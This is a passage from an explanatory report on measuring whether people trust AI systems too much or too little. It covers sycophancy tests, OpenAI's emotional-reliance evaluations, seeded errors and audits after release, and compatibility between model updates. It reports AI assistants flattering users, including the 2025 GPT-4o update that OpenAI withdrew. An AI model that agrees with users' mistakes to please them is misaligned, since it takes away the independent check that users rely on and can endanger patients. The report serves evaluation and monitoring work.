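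The team also needs to count how often the model corrects a wrong label after a correct hint. A nurse's opinion is evidence, especially if she has met the patient, and a model that ignored every hint would score perfectly on resistance to flattery despite ignoring that evidence. The two counts roughly correspond to *o* and *u*, with the model taking the advice.

Flattery is harmful because it removes the second opinion that users think they are getting. If a nurse believes an urgent letter is routine and the assistant agrees, she becomes more confident in a mistake that an independent assistant might have caught. The reliance test in the previous section would miss this because it used stored labels that couldn't change in response to the nurse. The team therefore needs to test for flattery separately if the product holds a conversation.

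Anthropic has published several tests of this kind. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. They traced it partly to training on human ratings, since people sometimes preferred a convincing, flattering reply over a correct one. Those assistants are long out of date, but when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic reported some sycophancy in every model it examined from either company except OpenAI's o3. Earlier that year, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much.

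If people prefer flattering replies, a product's satisfaction ratings can go up as its advice gets worse. A team that chooses between model versions by user ratings alone may select for flattery without noticing.

### How emotional reliance became a release test

Emotional reliance is unhealthy attachment to or dependence on an AI system. It is a separate problem from accepting false answers, and a person can be attached to a chatbot while doubting much of what it tells them. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the baseline safety tests for its future models. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) sets out the five steps that the company followed for this and for other mental-health risks:

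1. Define the problem by mapping the types of potential harm.
2. Begin to measure it, using tests, real conversations and user research.
3. Review the definitions and policies with outside experts in mental health and safety.
4. Reduce the risk by training the model further and changing the product.
5. Keep measuring, and make more changes where necessary.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies. The guide to emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from warning signs such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations.

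OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It warned that these estimates could change significantly, because small differences in method have a large effect on counts of rare events.

Suppose 1,500 of a million users are attached, and a detector finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,200 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The company would report a prevalence of 0.22%, but nearly half of the people counted would not be attached.

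Because live cases are rare, OpenAI also tests models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations before release. A grading model checks whether each reply complies with OpenAI's policy. The updated GPT-5 complied in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the August 2025 version. OpenAI chose conversations likely to draw out bad replies, so the 50% rate does not estimate how often ChatGPT complied in ordinary use.

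That choice also makes the newer model look slightly better than it is. If a team collects the cases that existing models handle badly, almost any different model will do better on them, just as students chosen because they did badly on one exam tend to do better on the next. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because other measures also improved. OpenAI estimated that the update reduced non-compliant replies in live traffic by about 80%. Clinicians who reviewed 507 replies found 42% fewer undesired ones from the newer model than from GPT-4o, an older model. The automated test implies a reduction of about 95%. The baselines differ, but a team that quoted only the automated result would be reporting the most favourable of the three figures.

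The clinicians also disagreed with one another. More than 170 contributed to the work, and across the mental-health topics, pairs of raters reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. If each clinician independently had an 85% chance of matching an ideal verdict, two of them would agree about 75% of the time. A score of 97% therefore measures how often the grading model found replies compliant with OpenAI's policy, not how many clinicians would approve of them.

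One of OpenAI's own examples shows how much people can disagree about a model's reply. A user tells ChatGPT that they prefer talking to AI than to real people. ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to the good things people provide and that the user deserves connection with others, then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier or better. The technology newsletter Platformer objected that this question invites the user to keep talking and compliment the chatbot. A therapist might ask a similar question to find out what the user is missing elsewhere, but a therapist doesn't work for a company that benefits when the client keeps talking. A policy that allows the question should give a reason for allowing it.

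### When the test and live use disagree

The next release came a month later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945 for emotional reliance, down from 0.986 for the October model. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.785, down from 0.812 for its predecessor. Early measurements in live use also suggested, with low statistical confidence, that the Instant model had become worse. They showed with high confidence that the Thinking model had improved, which contradicted the test.

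Both results may be right. The test conversations are typically very long, and OpenAI seeds them with bad replies from past models before the new model takes over, so the new model has to break a pattern it didn't start. In live use, it writes the earlier replies itself. A model that seldom starts an unhealthy exchange but is poor at getting out of one could therefore do well in practice despite doing badly on the test.

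The same document also gives the August 2025 model a score of 0.688, whereas its score two weeks earlier was 0.507. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change, and scores from different system cards can't be compared to show a trend. A team that wants a trend has to rerun the old models every time it changes the test, as OpenAI did here. OpenAI compared the new models with their predecessors but gave no pass mark, so an outsider can't tell how large a drop would have delayed the release.

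### Simulated users

By August 2026, OpenAI was also using simulated users. In this kind of test, the conversation isn't fixed in advance. A simulated person responds to whatever the model writes and pushes it towards bad replies, which can expose problems that emerge only after many exchanges. OpenAI then scores every reply from the model instead of only the last. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that month's ChatGPT update, gives the share of replies that complied with policy:

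| Simulated-user test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Emotional reliance** | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| **Mental health** | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| **Self-harm** | 0.816 | 0.839 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

For emotional reliance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961, down from 0.989 for the June model it replaced, so the share of non-compliant replies rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one in a 20-reply conversation would rise from about 20% to 55%. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so both figures are likely too high. The simulated users are also much more provocative than most real ones.

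OpenAI concluded that the new model was largely comparable to the old one and that only the drop on self-harm was statistically significant. In live experiments, it saw no increase in undesirable replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the tests and the live results differed.

The conclusion on emotional reliance is weaker than "comparable" suggests. With 1,000 independent replies from each model, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a difference this large. OpenAI found no significant difference, so presumably it scored fewer replies or the replies within each conversation were very similar. Either way, the test may have been too small to confirm a real tripling of the failure rate.

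Live experiments have the same difficulty. Suppose 0.03% of messages show signs of attachment and the old model answers one in ten of those badly. With 100,000 messages per model, the old model would give about three bad replies. A new model that was three times worse would give about nine, and that difference could easily be due to chance. With a million messages per model, the counts would be about 30 and 90, and the difference would be obvious. OpenAI did not publish the size of its August experiment. At most, the two results support the conclusions that emotional reliance may have become worse and that a large deterioration in ordinary use is unlikely if the experiment was big enough.

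### Users under 18

OpenAI applies stricter limits to users aged 13 to 17. It previewed its principles for this age group with outside experts, including the American Psychological Association. It trains the model not to take part in romantic roleplay with these users or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. When a teenager seems to need support, the model should encourage them to contact parents, teachers or other trusted people.

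OpenAI first published separate under-18 scores with the August update. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 for emotional reliance and the June model 0.937, but the difference was not statistically significant. The following month, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories: emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. The largest gains were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI attributes the more consistent behaviour to building the teen safety training into the model's main post-training, the stage that shapes how it responds to people. GPT-6 Astra also improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three simulated-user tests.

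Outside testers viewed the product for teenagers much less favourably. In October 2026, the child-safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The same study found that promised guardrails were not working as described (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

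These findings don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's scores. A model can improve in every category and still fall short of a child-safety group's standards. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra with the under-18 protections in place, whereas a real teenager gets them only if the system knows or correctly predicts their age. A good model score doesn't help a 14-year-old whom the system takes for an adult, so a team that makes a product for teenagers should test the whole path from account creation onwards.

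### From the model's replies to the user's behaviour

All these tests examine only the model's replies. The same reply can affect people very differently, as the experiments on hedges and source links showed, and a model that admits ignorance more often may even lead users to trust the answers it does give too much. A team would have to test users to find out. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, accompanied a randomised controlled trial of how chatbot use affects people. Such a trial takes far longer than an automated test, so a company can't wait for one before each update.

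Model tests are practical as a filter. The triage company could run them on every new version and reject any that guesses more, changes its labels more often or more readily agrees with a nurse's wrong opinion. Only versions that pass would go on to the test with nurses, which determines whether the product meets its limits on *o* and *u*.

The gap between replies and behaviour is wider for emotional reliance, because the harm develops over months and mostly outside the conversation. A chatbot could tell someone every evening that they deserve connection with other people, and the test would score each reply as compliant even if that person still spoke to nobody else.

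## Detecting misplaced trust after release

Suppose the triage assistant passes its tests and several hospitals begin to use it. Their 50 nurses handle about 10,000 referral letters a month. The team knew the right label for every letter in the test, but in the hospitals nobody knows it until much later, if ever, so the company can't simply count the errors that nurses accept. It can record how nurses respond to the labels, but each of the usual signals of misplaced trust has more than one explanation.

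| Change in the signal | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Nurses accept more labels** | The model makes fewer mistakes | Nurses have stopped checking |
| **Users edit drafts less** | The drafts are better | Users leave mistakes in |
| **Nurses override fewer labels** | Fewer labels need changing | Nurses defer to the assistant |
| **Checks take less time** | Practice has made nurses faster | Nurses skip parts of the letter |
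| **Complaints fall** | Fewer errors reach patients | People don't notice errors or have given up reporting them |

### Why the acceptance rate is ambiguous

As with the two invoice offices, the acceptance rate *A* adds the right labels that nurses accept to the wrong ones they accept:

*A* = (1 − *e*)(1 − *u*) + *e* × *o*.

The company can read *A* from its logs, and it knows from earlier evaluation that *e* is about 4%. That leaves one equation with two unknowns. Suppose *A* is 91.6%. Nurses who only just meet both limits, with *o* at 10% and *u* at 5%, would produce this figure:

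0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.912 + 0.004 = 0.916.

So would nurses who accept every wrong label and reject 8.75% of the right ones:

0.96 × 0.9125 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.876 + 0.04 = 0.916.

In the second case, every change a nurse makes to a label is a mistake. Any value of *o* from 0 to 100% fits an acceptance rate of 91.6%, with *u* between 4.6% and 8.75%. The acceptance rate is therefore a rough guide to *u* but not to *o*.

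Trends have the same weakness. If acceptance rises to 93.2%, *o* could have risen from 10% to 50%. The same increase could also come from *u* falling from 5% to 3.3%, or the model's error rate falling from 4% to 2.1%, either of which would be an improvement.

### Edits and overrides

Software that drafts text can measure how much of the draft users keep. In *KnowBench*, Kang and Zhang (2026) propose this measure as a benchmark for AI in medicine. They work for Knowtex, whose software drafts notes of doctors' appointments. Across more than a million signed notes, doctors kept 97.99% of the drafted text.

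Kang and Zhang state that accepted text is not necessarily correct, and Knowtex audits a sample of signed notes. But they withhold the figures that would show how much of the retained text was standard wording that doctors never intended to change. Knowtex also trains its models on doctors' corrections. This should remove the kinds of mistake doctors catch but leave the kinds they miss, so *o* could rise while the retention rate improves.

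Users may check an AI draft carefully and still change little, so a low edit rate doesn't prove that they trusted it blindly. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8% of the content of AI-drafted reports, but they reported no significant time savings because they still had to verify everything. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors edited only 34 of 144 drafted answers to patients. One doctor's explanation, "I didn't edit this as it's not completely wrong", sounds like over-reliance, but answers based on drafts received only 7 harmful ratings, compared with 14 for answers that doctors wrote themselves.

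People sometimes edit an AI system's output without correcting an error. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes simulated consultations in which physicians reviewed and edited an AI system's notes, often to shorten them. Independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits.

The content of edits can be more informative than their number. According to *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), doctors who replaced parts of AI-drafted notes added hedges more often than they removed them. A team that sees this pattern in its own product has reason to suspect that the drafts sound too certain.

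Overrides are just as hard to interpret. A lower override rate is an improvement only if most of the overrides that disappeared were mistaken. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that a new way of scoring the AI's confidence reduced clinicians' override rate from 88% to 33%, and treats this as a gain in trust.

Users can also be right to override a tool often. Suppose 2% of brain scans show a bleed, and a tool flags 95% of the scans with a bleed and 5% of the scans without one. About 72% of its alarms are then false, and radiologists should override them. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* cites research on this "accuracy paradox", in which a reasonably accurate tool seems poor to users because the condition is rare.

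*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision as well as the final one, as in the test for RAIR and RSR. Doing this for every letter would slow the nurses down, so the company might do it for a small random sample of letters.

### Checking time and complaints

Very short checks are the easiest to interpret. If a nurse accepts the label on a two-page letter after three seconds, she hasn't read the letter. Kang and Zhang suggest looking for high retention combined with almost no review time. A long check is harder to interpret, since the nurse may have been on the phone.

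Results also depend on how a study defines checking time. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied 14 American emergency departments in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*. They started timing when a doctor first typed or placed the cursor in a draft, and they excluded pauses of more than a minute. A doctor who read the whole draft before touching it would therefore appear to have spent no time on it.

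By this measure, doctors took about as long to edit AI-assisted notes as ordinary ones, although they typed 722 fewer characters in the AI-assisted notes. They may have spent more of that time reading. But doctors chose which notes to write with the AI, so the two sets may have differed in other ways.

Complaints arrive late and come only from people who noticed a problem. A patient who waits six weeks because of a wrong "routine" label may never find out why. Complaints can still reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. They are less useful for detecting emotional reliance, because an attached user may be satisfied. This is one reason OpenAI uses conversations to estimate how common emotional reliance is.

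### How people supervise coding agents

Some of the best field data on changes in reliance comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving each step as they gain experience, and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. Without the data on interruptions, this change would look like growing complacency.

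That is plausible, but the data is inconclusive. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had all the help they needed. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group who probably like the product and may give it harder tasks. Most importantly, nobody counted the mistakes that users should have interrupted but didn't.

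Approval rates also underrepresent the most trusting users. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. The 97% approval rate covers only the requests that people still see. A team should therefore report both its acceptance rate and the share of outputs that nobody reviewed.

Even for the requests that people do see, a high approval rate would be reasonable if nearly all the commands were safe. Anthropic had to plant dangerous commands in its experiment to show how many of them people miss.

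### Auditing a random sample

An audit resolves the ambiguity by showing which labels were right. The triage company could ask senior clinicians to review a random sample of letters without seeing the assistant's label or the nurse's decision. Reviewers who see the label first may repeat the nurse's mistake.

Sampling accepted and rejected labels separately helps. About one accepted label in 230 is wrong if *o* is 10%, and one in 23 if *o* is 100%. Among 300 accepted letters, the reviewers would expect to find about one error in the first case and 13 in the second.

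The rejected labels distinguish the two cases even more clearly, since 43% of them were wrong in the first and none were in the second. Twenty rejected letters would be enough to tell the two groups of nurses apart.

If a share *f* of accepted labels and a share *s* of rejected labels turn out to be wrong, then

*o* = *Af* / (*Af* + (1 − *A*)*s*).

The denominator is the current error rate *e*, so the company doesn't have to assume that the model is still wrong 4% of the time. With *f* at 0.44% and *s* at 43%, the numerator is 0.004 and the denominator 0.04, so *o* is 10%.

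Precise audits take a lot of reviewer time. To distinguish an *o* of 10% from one of 20%, the reviewers would need to read roughly 2,000 accepted letters. At two minutes each, that takes about 67 hours, or twice as long if two clinicians judge every letter.

Small audits can find serious problems. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi that used a language model to comment on clinicians' decisions. For 100 random cases, Penda's quality team compared the AI's advice with the patient's record before and after it. The team rated 85 pieces of advice as good or outstanding and none as harmful, but found that clinicians had ignored correct advice in many cases. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically instead of waiting for a clinician to ask.

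For drafted text, reviewers also need to find what is missing. *Beyond Time Saved* proposes that doctors write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before they look at the AI's draft. Comparing the two can reveal omissions, such as a patient's family circumstances, that a doctor reading only the draft would overlook.

### Seeded errors in live work

Seeded errors make *o* easier to measure because the team already knows the right answer. Airports have used a similar method, Threat Image Projection, for decades. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. Security officers press a button if they see a threat, and the software immediately shows whether it was a projected image.

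*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed 1.2 million threat image projection events from 728 officers at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An officer whose detection rate for projected threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

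However, the projected threats were easier to detect than the real items. Officers at one airport thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. *Test and Evaluation Plan* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) set out a laboratory test of the images' realism for the US aviation regulator. A company that seeds live work should likewise expect its measured *o* to be somewhat too low.

Detection of projected threats also rose over the four years. Officers may have become more skilled or may only have come to recognise the images. The triage company would need a steady supply of new errors to rule out recognition in its own results.

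Seeding can change behaviour as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searching for a rare letter T among many Ls missed fewer Ts when the researchers added trials that always contained one. With two possible targets, the benefit was greater for the one that appeared more often in the added trials. If the company seeded only urgent letters labeled "routine", nurses might get better at catching only those errors. The seeded errors should therefore reflect the mix of mistakes the model makes.

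Careless live seeding can hurt people. If the company put false labels on 100 real patients' letters each month and nurses accepted 10% of them, ten patients would get the wrong priority. The company should instead put the false labels on old letters, replace the patients' names, and add the letters to the nurses' queue. The software must remove each one as soon as the nurse decides, before anyone books an appointment or phones a patient. The 100 extra letters would take about three and a half hours a month in total, shared among 50 nurses.

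An airport officer who spots a projected threat has to inspect the same bag again without it, because the bag might also contain a real weapon. Officers may assume that a bag is safe when the software shows that no threat was projected. A nurse who questions a label and learns that the letter isn't a test could make the same mistake, so the message should tell her to keep pursuing her concern.

For agents, the team can change the approval request without changing the action itself. In Anthropic's experiment, testers saw a request to approve a dangerous action, but approving it would not run anything harmful.

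### Following up outcomes

Some errors become visible later, so the hospitals could check whether any patients labeled "routine" came to an emergency department within three months. This would catch some of the most harmful mistakes, including kinds the team hadn't thought to seed. But it would miss patients who recovered despite the wrong label, and it would rarely show that a patient with a routine need had taken an urgent appointment.

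Outcomes can also miss real differences in care. After Penda rebuilt its tool, Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Confirming a true difference of that size would take about 24,000 patients in each group. But independent physicians who reviewed the records found a clear difference, with 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group.

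Another of Penda's signals, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was a red warning, fell from 45% to 35%. Clinicians might just have learned which entries avoid a warning, but the lower error rate in that review makes it more likely that their care improved. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, co-wrote the study.

### Alarm thresholds and the response

The company should set its alarm threshold before release, when nobody has a bad result to explain away. Suppose it seeds 100 errors a month, about two per nurse, and raises an alarm if nurses accept 11 or more. If the true *o* is 5%, a false alarm will occur in about 1% of months. If *o* has risen to 15%, the alarm has about a 90% chance of going off that month, and at 20% it almost certainly will. Because each nurse sees so few seeded errors, correlation between the same nurse's decisions has little effect on these figures.

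The limit on *u* needs a separate alert. If reviewers read 200 rejected letters every quarter, they can estimate *u* to within about 0.6 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a rise from 5% to 6%.

Acceptance rates and checking times are useful for deciding when to run an extra audit. With 10,000 letters a month, chance alone will seldom move the acceptance rate by more than about half a percentage point. A jump of two points means something has changed, and an audit is needed to find out what.

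The company should also decide in advance who responds to an alarm and what that person may do. The first step is to protect patients, for example by hiding each label until the nurse has recorded her own. The team can then look for the cause. The accepted errors may come from one understaffed hospital or one kind of letter. The alarm may also have been false because a few of the seeded errors were ambiguous.

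If *o* has risen from 5% to 20%, nurses have gone from accepting about 20 wrong labels a month to accepting 80. Clinicians should also reread the letters from that period, starting with those labeled "routine", because those patients may still be waiting. If *o* stays above the limit after the changes, the hospitals should stop using the assistant for the affected letters.

Korom and colleagues found that clinicians could begin to ignore the tool's warnings when the threshold for them was too low. The people who monitor a product are likely to respond the same way to alarms that go off too often.

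### A running estimate of trust

Monthly figures describe a group of users after the fact. A more ambitious system would estimate each user's trust continuously and intervene as soon as it became misplaced. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that attempts this and tested it with 15 people on hiring, financial and legal tasks.

CRiDiT keeps two scores between 0 and 1. The human trust score, *H*, comes mainly from whether the user accepts each response, with a smaller contribution from the user's own ratings. The trustworthiness score, *M*, comes from evidence about the system, such as errors and corrections. The trust gap at step *t* is

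Δ*ₜ* = *Hₜ* − *Mₜ*.

CRiDiT classes the user as over-trusting if the gap is above a threshold *τ*, under-trusting if it is below −*τ*, and well calibrated otherwise. Ding and colleagues set the threshold at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring, because they wanted the system to react sooner when the stakes were higher.

In one legal session, the user started with a trust score of 0.658 and the system with a trustworthiness score of 0.925, a gap of −0.267. A hidden observer then introduced a flaw, which lowered the system's score to 0.730. The user didn't react, and at the next step their trust rose to 0.876, so the gap became +0.146. A second flaw reduced the system's score to 0.492 and widened the gap to +0.384. The user's trust fell only after the second flaw, to 0.650.

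Across all 15 sessions, Ding and colleagues logged 144 steps and found three places where the system departed from its own requirements:

- **The starting score.** *M* began at the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, which is not evidence about the task at hand. Users' trust scores started at 0.658 on average, so CRiDiT classed all 15 people as under-trusting before they had asked anything.
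- **The thresholds.** Legal tasks had the strictest threshold but the fewest alarms, at 64% of steps compared with 82% for financial tasks, because the gaps in legal sessions happened to be smaller. Overall, CRiDiT would have called for action on 103 of the 144 steps, or 71.5%.
- **The remedy.** The policy prescribed explanations for over-trusting users. Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust in which the observer used them, while explanations that added background narrowed it in only one of four.

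The last result is weaker than it looks because CRiDiT counts a correction as evidence in the system's favour, which raises *M* and shrinks the gap even if the user's trust doesn't change. In three of the six cases, the user's trust rose. The standard warning to verify the output, by itself, left *H* unchanged on 21 of 26 over-trust steps.

Ding and colleagues present the work as a test of the design and draw no conclusions about users in general. The observer chose when to introduce flaws and remedies and entered the evidence behind *M*. A working product would instead have to detect errors automatically, and if it could do so reliably, it could simply correct them.

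The gap also has the same weakness as the acceptance rate. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time. One user accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, and another accepts 90% of answers at random. Their acceptance rates are the same, so a score based mainly on acceptance would be similar for both, although *o* is 0 for the first user and 90% for the second. Ding and colleagues reach the related conclusion that a future version should compare the underlying evidence instead of two summary scores.

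Another suggestion is to set thresholds according to the gaps that usually occur in each context. This would reduce alarms, but in a workplace where everyone over-trusts the system, over-trust would count as normal.

### Privacy and surveillance at work

All these methods collect information about people at work. The triage company would hold records of how long each nurse spent on each letter and which errors she accepted, along with patients' medical details. Anthropic limited the same privacy problem by having Claude, rather than its staff, read and classify sessions, but staff then couldn't check the classifications by hand.

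Hospital managers may want scores for individual nurses. The European Union requires extra training for airport officers who detect too few projected threats, and some airports reward or penalise officers according to their scores. A reasonable argument for scoring individuals is that one nurse who accepts everything without reading it can endanger many patients.

But scoring individuals reliably takes far more data than most workplaces can provide. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between officers' scores that reflects real differences in skill. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, and it required about 125 projected threats per officer on average. For decisions with consequences for an individual, they recommend at least 0.8, which required about 214. At two seeded errors a month, a nurse would need almost nine years to encounter 214.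 If nurses resemble airport officers in this respect, differences in a ranking of nurses after six months would mostly reflect chance.

Penalties can also distort the results. The airport's data recorded which projected threats officers caught but not how often they raised false alarms. A nurse whose pay depended only on catching seeded errors could improve her score by rejecting every doubtful label, which would raise *u*.

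The company can avoid most of this by giving hospitals only group results, as it did in the test before release. Nurses should know in advance that the queue contains seeded errors, what the software records and who can see those records. The software can show each nurse her own mistakes privately, and the company can delete the link to her name soon afterwards. A nurse who accepts hundreds of labels within three seconds each will stand out without any score, and a senior colleague can ask her why, since she may have been covering two jobs that week.

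## Keeping trust matched to the system after updates

People who use an AI product for months learn where it tends to fail, and they focus their checks there. An update can suddenly make that knowledge wrong, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which discharged patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and over a year the doctor learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a model that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps accepting the predictions for them.

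### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right).

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors.

To see how compatibility affects people, the researchers had online workers play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. A worker could accept Marvin's answer or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

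Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the updated Marvin made errors only on some of the objects it had misjudged before, such as small blue squares, and these teams did better than teams with no update. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly. Until the workers learned the new pattern, these teams did worse than teams that kept the less accurate Marvin.

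The workers could relearn fairly quickly because they saw after every round whether they had been right. A lawyer who accepts a wrong label may not find out for years, so the recovery in the experiment is probably a best case.

Ordinary training does little to prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second model was better overall every time, but compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%.

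### Fewer errors, but more of them undetected

Suppose the contract assistant makes 40 errors per 1,000 liability labels, all in clauses with unusual wording. The lawyers have learned this, so they check unusual clauses carefully, catching 90% of the errors there, and accept standard clauses with little checking. A new version makes only 30 errors per 1,000 labels, but 20 of them are in standard clauses that depend on a definition elsewhere in the contract.

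| Per 1,000 liability labels | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors in familiar places** | 40 | 10 |
| **Errors in new places** | 0 | 20 |
| **Errors the lawyers catch** | 36 | 9 |
| **Undetected errors** | 4 | 21 |
| **Over-reliance rate (*o*)** | 10% | 70% |

The model makes a quarter fewer errors, but five times as many go undetected as before. The compatibility score is 940/960, or about 98%, which would look reassuring in a management report.

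The company's limit is 4 undetected errors per 1,000 labels. To meet it with the new version, the lawyers would have to catch 17 of the 20 new errors. If they caught none, the company could tolerate only 3 new errors per 1,000 labels, which requires a compatibility score of about 99.7%. Catching none is an extreme assumption, but people who have found standard clauses reliable for a year have little reason to read them closely.

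Under-reliance can rise too. The new version correctly labels 30 unusual clauses that the old one got wrong. If the lawyers overrule 10 of those labels out of habit, *u* goes up by about one percentage point.

### How often updates break right answers

Researchers call it a negative flip when the old version of a model gets a case right and the new version gets it wrong. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) measured flips in several language models after training each version for the same task. Between Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, accuracy on a multiple-choice test of language understanding barely changed, from 72.7% to 72.9%. But 10.3% of the questions went from right to wrong, and slightly more went from wrong to right. The compatibility score, which is the share of Llama 1's correct answers that Llama 2 also got right, was about 86%.

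Flips were more common when the two versions had similar accuracy. A small routine update may therefore disturb users' habits more than a big improvement does.

Papers also define the flip rate differently. Echterhoff and colleagues divide the number of flips by the total number of questions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide it by the number of questions the old model got right, which gives 1 − *C*. The Llama update has a flip rate of 10% by the first definition and 14% by the second.

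Both papers used small open models, most of them now old. More accurate models make fewer errors in total, so fewer can be new, and *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that flip rates gradually declined as models matured. But in the contract example, an update that made only 2% of the previously right answers wrong caused serious harm.

A team can cause flips without changing the model. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures them when a team replaces only the retriever, the component that finds documents for the model to read.

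### Training for compatibility

Developers can train a new model to avoid such errors. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss *L*:

*L*<sub>c</sub> = *L* + λ*D*.

The term *D*, called dissonance, is the loss on only those cases that the old model got right. A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily relative to old ones. In the paper's tests, a moderate λ raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but raising compatibility further reduced accuracy noticeably more.

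Echterhoff and colleagues adapt the idea to language models by training a "compatibility adapter", a small set of extra weights on top of the new base model. Training keeps the adapted model close to the ordinary new version wherever it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) correctly, and pulls it towards the old version wherever it doesn't. For the Llama update, the adapter reduced flips from 10.3% of questions to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 79.5%, perhaps because it combined what both versions had learned.

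The results were worse when the old model was weak. Microsoft's Phi 1 solved 3.4% of a set of school maths problems, and its successor solved 30%. The adapter reduced the successor's score to 27% and prevented almost no flips. In another Phi update, flips rose slightly with the adapter. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) warns of a related problem in image classifiers, where protecting the old categories can make the model worse at new ones.

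Compatibility also matters when a developer trains a model to decline questions it can't answer, since the model may also start declining questions it used to answer correctly. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) treats keeping those correct answers as a constraint and sets the threshold for declining according to how many of them the model would lose.

A company that rents its model from a vendor usually can't retrain it, but it may be able to keep the old version and send risky cases there. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests. Only one of the three updates they highlight showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three of the 164 programming problems tested. In the others, using the old model lost about as many correct answers as it recovered. No single warning signal worked for every task and update, and all the signals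 required access to the model's internal values, which vendors of closed models generally don't provide.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

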